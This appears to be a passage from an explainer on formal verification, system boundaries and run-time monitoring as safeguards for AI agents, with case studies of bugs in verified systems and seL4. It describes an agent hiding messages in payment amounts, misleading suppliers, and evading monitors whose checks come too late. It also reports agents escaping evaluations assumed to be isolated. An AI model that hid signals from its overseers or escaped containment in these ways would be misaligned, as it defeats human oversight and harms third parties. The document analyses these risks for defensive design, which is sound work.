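- In a small market where everyone else trades \$2,000 a day, the agent's \$1,000 would be a third of all trading and could move the price. If a thousand firms run the same agent, together they can spend \$1 million a day, although every firm's invariant holds.
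- The agent can mislead a payee. A \$10 deposit with a message that confirms a large order may persuade a supplier to make \$5,000 worth of goods that nobody wants. The loss is five times the agent's daily limit, and it falls on someone else.

Removing the message field would prevent the false order, but the agent could still send information through its payments. Each payment can be any of 5,000 amounts from 1 cent to \$50, so it can carry about 12 bits, and 20 payments can carry about 246 bits. At roughly one bit per letter, that is enough to send a few sentences to a payee who knows the code. If the agent may pay only the exact amounts of invoices that a person has approved, it can signal only through timing, order and which invoices it pays.

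### Someone else's server

A commenter on Dickson's essay raised a more general problem. A programmer can prove that a C program never writes past the end of its memory buffers, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But if the program sends requests over the internet, a particular sequence of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered fault in an old version of the MySQL database somewhere. The commenter asked how anyone could even specify, let alone prove, that the program will never send that sequence.

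Whether an agent's requests harm a server depends on the server's code, which the proof doesn't include. A limit of ten requests a minute is an invariant of the agent, but it doesn't show that ten requests are harmless. An agent can keep to its limit and still contribute to a surge that starts a retry storm, so the only rule certain to protect an unknown server is to send it nothing.

Testing helps if the interface is very small. If the agent can send three kinds of request, there are 363 sequences of up to five requests, and the server's owner can try them all. With 50 kinds there are about 319 million, which would take about ten years to test at one per second. Even a complete test covers only the server's state on the day of the test, and other customers' requests may change that state.

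Omohundro's answer to such problems is to make the servers provably secure too. In the same discussion, he wrote that his aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, which requires verified software, hardware and cryptography throughout. If a server's owner proves that it handles every permitted request correctly, the agent's designer needs to prove only that the agent sends permitted requests. But Omohundro thinks society is unlikely to replace its insecure power-grid controllers, phone systems and voting machines until some big event forces it to. Until then, an agent that uses the open internet will deal with many servers that nobody has verified.

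### What a wider interface costs

The payments example shows how the invariant covers less of the possible harm as the agent gains more freedom.

| What the agent may do | What an invariant can cover | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Pay approved invoices in exact amounts | Payee, amount and total | Whether the approvals were right |
| Make 20 payments of up to \$50 to listed payees | Payee and total | Purpose, effect on prices, signals in the amounts |
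| Do the same and attach messages | Payee and total | Also what payees do because of the messages |
| Use a web browser and a card with a \$1,000 daily limit | Total spent on the card | Almost everything else, including contracts, accounts and posts |

The same spending limit holds in each of the last three rows. In the last row it does little to restrict the agent, since signing a contract costs nothing on the day. A designer who reports only that the system has a proven spending limit would not distinguish these three cases.

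Users have good reasons to want wider interfaces. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so a firm that allows only verified operations will probably leave some useful work undone. CaMeL's refusals are a measured example of this loss. A narrow interface excludes little of the work of paying bills, because most of it already has a fixed form, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers is useless without free-form messages.

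### Where to draw the boundary

The *system boundary* separates what the certificate's model describes from what it leaves out. It should enclose every route by which the agent can cause the effect in question. If the payment agent also has a browser in which someone has saved a card number, the gatekeeper's total can miss some of the agent's spending. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* recommends encapsulating most components, which leaves fewer behaviors for the specification to cover, and verifying the system from end to end to catch mistakes in how the components connect.

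The invariant should concern quantities that the gatekeeper controls. Spending is a good choice because only approved payments change it, whereas prices can change without the gatekeeper's approval. In the online service, the agent's jobs are a better choice than the total load because the gatekeeper can cap them. Assuming a limit on other users' jobs requires separate evidence or a quota.

One boundary should also enclose all the agents that draw on the same resource. Five payment agents, each limited to \$1,000 a day by its own gatekeeper, can together spend \$5,000 a day. Omohundro gives the example of someone who uses many self-driving vehicles to block roads for extortion. Each vehicle could pass every check on its own driving, so he also wants formal models of the traffic and social levels. Those are harder to write than a model of one vehicle.

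Some harm will always lie outside the boundary, so actions that people can reverse are safer to permit. Chen, Wang and colleagues compare an agent to a partly trusted human delegate, and recommend limiting its authority and planning for recovery. If the bank holds each payment for a day, a person can cancel those that look wrong. Nobody can recall a message that a payee has already acted on, which is another reason to leave out the message field.

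The boundary can extend only as far as someone is able to enforce the rules. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Australian government commissioned and published in August, sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share:

- Under *singular governance*, one organization controls every agent. A firm whose own agents approve and pay its invoices can put them all behind one gatekeeper.
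- Under *federated governance*, several organizations use a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. No member can change the others' agents, so a limit on total spending or message content has to be part of the marketplace's rules.
- In *open environments*, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority, and some of the other parties are unknown.

The framework is an analysis and doesn't test any controls, but it helps decide who has to enforce an assumption. The firm's certificate for its internal agents may assume that other agents follow the firm's message format. When the firm connects its agents to a marketplace, the marketplace operator has to enforce that assumption, and on the open internet there may be no one to enforce it. For open environments, Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent with a locked-down operating scope from a general-purpose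 agent. A locked-down payment agent can still satisfy its spending invariant when dealing with unknown parties, because the firm's own gatekeeper enforces that invariant.

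## How verified and isolated systems have failed at their edges

The payment gatekeeper's theorem assumes that every action passes through the checker and that each real payment matches its record. Developers of verified software have long relied on similar assumptions, and researchers have since tested some of them. The results show where proved systems fail in practice, at least when their surroundings are other software and hardware.

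### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A *distributed system* is a group of computers that cooperate over a network. Many keep copies of the same data on several machines so that the service continues when one crashes. The computers exchange messages according to a *protocol*, which programmers often implement wrongly because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs of their code. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like one reliable server. Chapar stores values under names, and its proof concerns causal order, which means, for example, that a client who can see a reply should also see the message it answers.

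Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, comparing the systems with one another, and testing them with a tool that duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and produced operating-system errors.

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer joining verified code to its surroundings | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
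| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports that a targeted search for protocol bugs found none. The parts with bugs usually had only a few hundred lines of code. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in the layer connecting its verified code to the rest of the system.

### Assumptions about networks, disks and memory

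Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose packets or deliver them twice. Suppose a client stores "NA" under a name and then replaces it with a request. A second client reads the request and stores a reply. If the network now delivers the first update again, the server reapplies it and "NA" overwrites the request. A third client then sees the reply but not the request, which the proof was supposed to exclude.

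Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the property holds whenever the network behaves as the proof assumes, but the proof does not protect the third client when the network behaves differently.

Also, when a server missed a single packet, its clients never saw the update in that packet. They sometimes missed later updates too, because the server held back any that depended on the missing one.

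Verdi also had problems with how it used the disk. The server saved a snapshot of its state every 1,000 events, but it deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely written, so a crash between the two steps lost data. When restarting after a crash, the server also treated any failure to open the snapshot file as if no snapshot existed. A common error, such as having too many files open, could therefore make it answer clients as if it had no state from before the crash.

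One Verdi bug appeared in code that a tool had generated from the verified source. When a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server listed the missing requests with a function that calls itself once for each entry. The function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The server that was catching up could crash the others one after another until the whole group was down. The proof didn't account for memory use, so memory was a missing state variable.

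Nine of the 11 bugs in the joining layer could make a server crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's developers had not tried to prove that their systems keep making progress, so these failures didn't contradict their theorems. But users copy data across several servers in large part to keep it available.

### Faulty specifications and tools

IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once, although the code ensured this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the removal of duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter built on IronFleet to reach any value after a single operation.

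The payment gatekeeper also needed an exactly-once guarantee from its bank. IronFleet's developers disputed that omitting this guarantee was a bug. They had known about the omission and did not understand the property they proved to include exactly-once delivery. They added a comment to the code to say so.

Chapar's specification bug was a plain mistake in an example client. A check meant to detect a missing photo instead tested a condition the program had just confirmed, so the check could never fail.

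Bugs in verification tools could leave a developer with no proof at all. IronFleet's download included a theorem prover that crashed at startup because its libraries were incompatible. The build tool did not detect the crash and reported that every program had passed verification, even one that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues concluded that developers have to test the assumptions behind a proof. They built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, partly by breaking the verified code on purpose to check that verification fails. Their tool could imitate a bad network because the rules for UDP define what may happen to a packet, whereas a firm that depends on its customers' behavior has no such rules to test against.

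### Failures that never happened

A count of the bugs found in verified systems leaves out those that the proofs prevented. To get some idea of these, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers caution against comparing the totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger, have many users and already had bug reports, whereas the researchers searched the verified ones by hand.

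A protocol proof would not have covered most of the reported bugs in the sample. Only about 2% were in protocols, and about 70% were in management tools and in the software that stores data on each machine.

The study attributes the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified part can violate its proved property only if the code has a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it. If each happened one time in 100, independently, both would happen together one time in 10,000. Real mistakes are probably less independent, because the same people often write the code and the specification. In the unverified layer that joins the parts, a single mistake is enough to cause a bug.

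Tests of compilers allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because the testers looked for bugs in both verified and unverified programs. The tests that found faults in CompCert's unverified parts covered 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. An equal share would have been about 30. The compilers differ in size and features, so the proof may not account for the whole difference.

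Heiser (2026), a leader of the seL4 project, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. By that rule, an ordinary program of 10,000 lines has 10 to 30 bugs. Nobody can observe how many a proof would have prevented, or which would have caused harm.

Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers, which partly explains why the bugs they found were concentrated at the edges. MIT's course notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, say only that the researchers found no bugs in the verified parts. The notes add that verifying the operating system and tools as well would take an enormous amount of work and would reveal mismatches between those parts.

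### A proved protocol in unproved code

Verdi implements Raft, a protocol that keeps a group of servers identical by having them apply the same commands in the same order. Raft has a machine-checked proof, but most programs that use it are ordinary code written from the published description.

In 2026 Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. Their test ran three servers, sent them random commands and disrupted the network. In one run, the servers agreed after 243 commands, but one then applied a different 244th command from the other two.

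The report describes three bugs in HashiCorp Raft. In the protocol's formal specification, each server finishes handling one message before starting the next. But HashiCorp's programmers let servers handle heartbeats, the routine messages that show the leader is still running, alongside other work. A heartbeat could therefore change a server's record of the current leadership period during another operation. As a result, servers could apply different commands, and two servers could win the same election.

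The remaining bugs could leave one server or the whole group stuck. They involve sending a saved state to a server that has fallen behind and transferring leadership on request. Raft's formal specification covers neither operation.

Antithesis benefits when developers worry about bugs like these. Its report gives details for only one implementation, and because the tests inject faults aggressively, they don't show how often users encounter the bugs. But the company published its test and its bug report, so others can check the findings. Lim also says that programmers who started without a formal specification would produce far more bugs, but the report gives no data to support this.

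Machine-checked verification can cover an implementation, so Lim's broader conclusion that it covers only the model goes too far. Verdi's developers proved properties of their Raft code, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol mistakes in it. But three of Verdi's eight bugs appeared when a server had fallen behind, which is also when one of HashiCorp's bugs occurs.

Researchers proved in 2005 that the handshake in the Wi-Fi standard WPA2 was secure, but in 2017 others broke it by exploiting a step the proof had left out.

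### What the seL4 proof assumes

The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, controls which programs may use which parts of memory. Its developers publish the assumptions behind their proof. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, these include the following:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors are correct, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel leave it in a valid state.
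- The hardware matches its formal model, and the kernel correctly manages the *caches*, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. Only the proof that secrets stay confidential needs this assumption.

The developers acknowledge on the same page that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof therefore covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

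In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let a program read data it has no permission to see. Both depend on traces that earlier work leaves in the processor's internal state, so the hardware model was missing state variables. *Crisis*, a post by Trustworthy Systems, the group that develops seL4, acknowledged that Meltdown affected the kernel and that Spectre attacks were possible both on the kernel and between programs running on it.

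In September 2017, two of the group's researchers had already argued that operating systems could not be free of such timing leaks until manufacturers specified how long their processors' operations take.

Neither flaw contradicts the confidentiality theorem, because the theorem excludes timing. But a customer who read it as a promise that secrets never leak would have been wrong. In April 2018, seL4 added protections against both flaws for x86 processors (seL4, 2018). Its release table lists these protections as unverified when they appeared, so the fix added code that the proof did not cover.

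Cache management has also caused trouble. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2024) report in *seL4 13.0.0* that on some Arm processors, a program that bypassed the cache could still see the old contents of memory the kernel had cleared, though they considered this unlikely to be exploitable. In 2026, seL4 16.0.0 fixed a more serious fault that could crash the kernel when a program asked for cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. This fault affected verified configurations on Armv7 processors too, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance works.

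The 2024 notes and seL4 (2025) describe other kernel crashes as security problems, all of which affected only unverified configurations. For version 17.0.0, seL4's developers also audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. They thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems that this release fixed. A published list of assumptions helps with such an audit by narrowing the search to a few specific pieces of code.

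The seL4 project is now trying to bring timing into the proof. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the kernel has to either divide each part of the processor's internal state between programs or reset it when switching programs. The switch also has to end at a predictable time, because its length could otherwise reveal what the previous program did. Earlier research found that x86 and two Arm platforms had no instruction for resetting many of these parts, which made some leaks impossible to close.

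Sison's group and ETH Zürich have since added the missing features to a processor platform that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. They are changing the hardware to satisfy the model, much as a designer might confine an agent to a narrow interface.

Sison also describes a gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it. The seL4 manual explains in English what each request to the kernel does. Researchers who verified part of a library that runs on the kernel assumed that requests behave as they expected from such descriptions. The kernel proof shows that the C code follows a formal specification, but nobody had proved that this specification has the properties the library needs. Sison reports that the missing proofs are almost complete for some requests.

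### Evaluations that were not isolated

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached other organizations' real systems during evaluations the companies had assumed were isolated. Krentsel and colleagues, summarizing the companies' own reports, write that Anthropic found three such cases in a review of 141,006 runs. They recommend that engineers treat isolation as an assumption of the model and verify it before an evaluation begins.

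## Checking the model's assumptions during operation

An engineer who verifies isolation before an evaluation knows only that it holds at the start. Someone may open a network connection an hour later. Similarly, new customers may join an online service after the designer has certified the agent's filter. A *run-time monitor* checks throughout operation whether the model still fits the measurements. If it doesn't, the monitor raises an alarm so that something safer can take over, whereas a filter that learns would update its model. Defenders of run-time monitoring argue that a guarantee can rest on uncertain assumptions if the system detects violations in time.

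### What a monitor compares

A monitor that only watches for unsafe states reacts too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, note that an operator can often suspend a faulty program but cannot undo a car's motion. If cars must stay at least a foot apart, the monitor has to check the stopping distance at the current speed.

The model also has to be checked during operation. Mitsch and Platzer's method tests whether the model allows any path from one reading to the next. If the model is $\dot x = x^2 + x$ and the first reading is 2, a second reading of 3 fits, but a reading of 1 does not, because $x$ can only rise from 2. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts inside the invariant and every check passes, the system is still inside. For the online service with $\dot x = u$, a rise of 12 points in a minute when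 the agent added only 2 would fail the check.

The check has to allow for sensor error. Suppose the load sensor can be off by 2 points either way. The change between two readings can then differ from the model's prediction by up to 4 points even when the model is right. If a new customer adds 3 points a minute and the monitor compares each reading only with the one a minute earlier, it may never raise an alarm, although the customer adds 30 points in ten minutes. Mitsch and Platzer instead carry forward the range of true values that all the earlier readings allow, which detects the extra load by the third minute at the latest.

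Chance errors also cause false alarms. If they make one reading in a thousand look suspicious, a monitor that checks every minute raises a false alarm about 1.4 times a day. If it waits for three suspicious readings in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms come about once in 1,900 years. But a real violation then continues for about three minutes before anything responds.

### What the delay costs

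Suppose load that the model leaves out can arrive at 10% of capacity per minute, and the alarm comes three minutes after it starts. Until then the agent withdraws none of its jobs. The service gains 30% in that time, so the agent has to stop adding jobs at 70% load. In general, if unmodeled load can arrive at rate $w$ and the delay is $\tau$, the free room must be at least

$$w\,\tau.$$

The fallback then has to remove load faster than $w$ to bring the service's load back down. If it removes 15% per minute, the load falls by 5% per minute and returns to 70% after six minutes. As with fixed margins, this works only while the agent has jobs left to withdraw, so the designer also needs a bound on the total outside load.

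If the unmodeled load arrives at 20% per minute instead, it uses up the 30% in 90 seconds, before the alarm goes off. With this scheme, the model can leave out the other customers, but the designer still has to know how fast their load could grow.

For this problem, a monitor also leaves more capacity unused than a fixed margin does. With $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 0.1$, the filter with a fixed margin leaves only 10% unused because it responds to the load directly, without first establishing that the model is wrong. A monitor is more useful against faults that a margin can't absorb. For example, withdrawing jobs may stop reducing the load because clients have begun to resend their requests. The fallback then has to be something else, such as refusing new requests.

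### Simplex designs

The *simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A decision module lets the untrusted controller act only while the trusted one could still recover the system. *Auto GCAS*, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, has a fallback of this kind. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the fallback is a fixed maneuver in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

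Proving that the trusted controller works can be difficult for a complicated machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. At each step:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, which may also be faulty, proposes a plan that begins with this command and continues with a way back to safety.
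3. The decision module predicts where the plan leads. If the system stays safe throughout, even when the last command repeats forever, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has one to follow.

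In this design, the check has to cover the untrusted command and then the whole fallback, up to a state where the system can remain, such as a car parked at the roadside. A check that covered only the command and the start of the fallback could approve a command when the car is already too close to a wall to stop.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that imperfect neural networks guided toward the center of a circle. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. The decision module kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart and a group of 15 at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just above the required 1,500. The module predicted the flights using the same equations as the simulation, so these tests are evidence that checking can make up for bad controllers, but they don't show whether it can make up for a bad model.

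The monitors in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) cover this case too, because they check the whole model as well as the controller. But if a monitor raises an alarm, the stored plan may no longer be safe, because its proof depends on the model that has just failed. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system recovers if the fallback acts from the start of the violation. If the alarm comes later, the fallback again needs the margin $w\tau$.

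### Violations that do not show

A monitor can only check what someone measures. Mitsch and Platzer point out that sensors may be unable to read the variables that determine whether a model is accurate, so the monitor has to infer them from others. For example, the customers who rushed only above 80% load gave no sign below that level that they would rush. At 97% load the service had about 13 seconds left, so an alarm after three minutes would be useless.

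With the payment agent, the violation may never show. If the agent misleads a supplier with a false order, the gatekeeper's records still match the bank's, so someone would have to ask the supplier to discover it.

### Fallbacks that do harm

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone could land at the nearest emergency site and that aircraft could circle until people intervene. Both responses put the machine in a state that is safe for some time. An agent that people depend on may have no such state. If an agent orders medicines for a hospital and its monitor raises an alarm, continuing may produce wrong orders, but stopping leads to shortages. A trading halt similarly harms an investor who needs cash. The hospital needs staff who can take over the ordering, and if many hospitals use the same agent and monitor, one unusual day could require staff at all of them to step in at once.

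Mitsch and Platzer distinguish a bad command, which a monitor can discard before it reaches the motors, from a physical effect that has already happened. Similarly, an email that reveals a customer's data can't be taken back once it is sent. If the alarm comes three minutes later, the recipient may already have copied the data. Holding every outgoing message for four minutes would give the monitor time to cancel the email, but only if the evidence appears before the message goes out. No holding period is long enough if the first sign of trouble would be the public's reaction, because people can react only after the message is sent.

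### Predicting when an agent will leave its limits

An earlier warning would reduce the room that a delay requires. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, a paper from April, propose a system that forecasts when an AI agent will cross its limits. It scores how far the agent's actions have drifted from their usual pattern, how unequally the system blocks requests from different groups of people, and how stable the system's own alarm settings are. A score of 1 means no sign of trouble, and 0 means the limit. A weighted average of the three scores gives an index $VI$. The system fits a straight line with slope $b$ to the last 50 values of the index and, if the slope is negative, estimates the time to the boundary as

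$$t^* = -\frac{VI}{b}.$$

In one worked example, an agent screens 500 loan applications. The share of minority applicants it blocks climbs steadily from 12% to 38%, while the share for everyone else stays at 12%. The limit on the gap between the two shares is 25 percentage points. After 300 applications, the index is 0.760 and is falling by 0.000624 per application, so the estimate $t^*$ is about 1,220 applications. The gap reaches its limit after about 181 more. The estimate is far too long because the two healthy scores keep the average high.

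Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative, but it can overstate the time left, which is dangerous for a warning. In their example, a separate limit on the gap, not $t^*$, triggers the intervention. They suggest forecasting each score separately, which would fix this case, but a straight-line forecast would still give no warning of a sudden rush.

The paper does not measure how well the system works. Both of its worked examples use assumed numbers, and it leaves testing on data for later work. It compares the design with 11 failures that other researchers had documented in AI agents, and judges the design's coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one.

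Their main theorem is that the system always has a safe course of action, because it can either tighten its own limits or stop the agent. They call the theorem deliberately weak, because a stopped agent counts as safe and they don't model what happens afterwards. To keep the agent within its limits without stopping it, the system would have to tighten them faster than the agent's behavior drifts. That requires a bound on the speed of the drift, much as the load example requires $w$.

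### Contracts between components

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. For the online service, the operator could promise that other customers add at most 10% per minute, and the agent's filter could assume that limit. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines such contracts with the simplex switch, so that components can run untrusted controllers and still meet their guarantees to one another.

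*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, argues that AI agents need a chain of at least three contracts, in which each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything, and rejects a plan to enter during rest hours. The second checks whether the robot is certified for current conditions, and cancels the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third uses barrier functions and emergency stops while the robot moves.

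If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

This bound holds even if the layers tend to fail together. With 99% for each layer, the bound is 97%. If that is the chance for one task, the chance for 100 independent tasks in a row is about 5%.

Finding these probabilities is an open problem. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, so ordinary statistical methods don't apply directly. Engineers also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever they replace the language model. In a standard contract, nothing is guaranteed once an assumption is broken. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation, as input-to-state safety guarantees weaken with the size of a disturbance. That requires a way to measure how far a behavior is from the permitted ones. Such measures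 exist for speeds and temperatures, but not for the meaning of a plan written in ordinary language.

They derive the three layers from the order in which information becomes available: the request first, then the state of the surroundings, then the robot's motion. But none of the layers can check information that arrives only after the task is over, such as whether a resident acted on bad advice. They also acknowledge that their design doesn't check messages from other agents, and they propose a further layer to do so.

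### Does monitoring concede the point?

Ammann and other advocates of guaranteed safety recommend run-time monitors as additional protection. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says anyone who believed they had a guarantee would have no use for it.

The certificate guarantees that the load stays within capacity provided the model is right, so a monitor checks the model while the service runs. Monitoring would be unnecessary if the certificate guaranteed that nothing could overload the real service.

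A monitor can also support a theorem with weaker assumptions. The original certificate relied on nobody except the agent changing the load. With a monitor and a fallback, the designer can instead assume that other customers add at most 10% per minute, that the alarm comes within three minutes, that the fallback removes load faster than it arrives, and that the fallback doesn't run out of jobs to withdraw.

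Hatfield-Dodds's objection still partly applies to these new assumptions, because the monitor can't check all of them in time. For example, it can detect load arriving at 20% per minute only after the service has overflowed. The service's operator can prevent this by limiting the rate at which the service accepts jobs, but nobody can set a comparable limit on how fast other people pass on a message that the agent has published.
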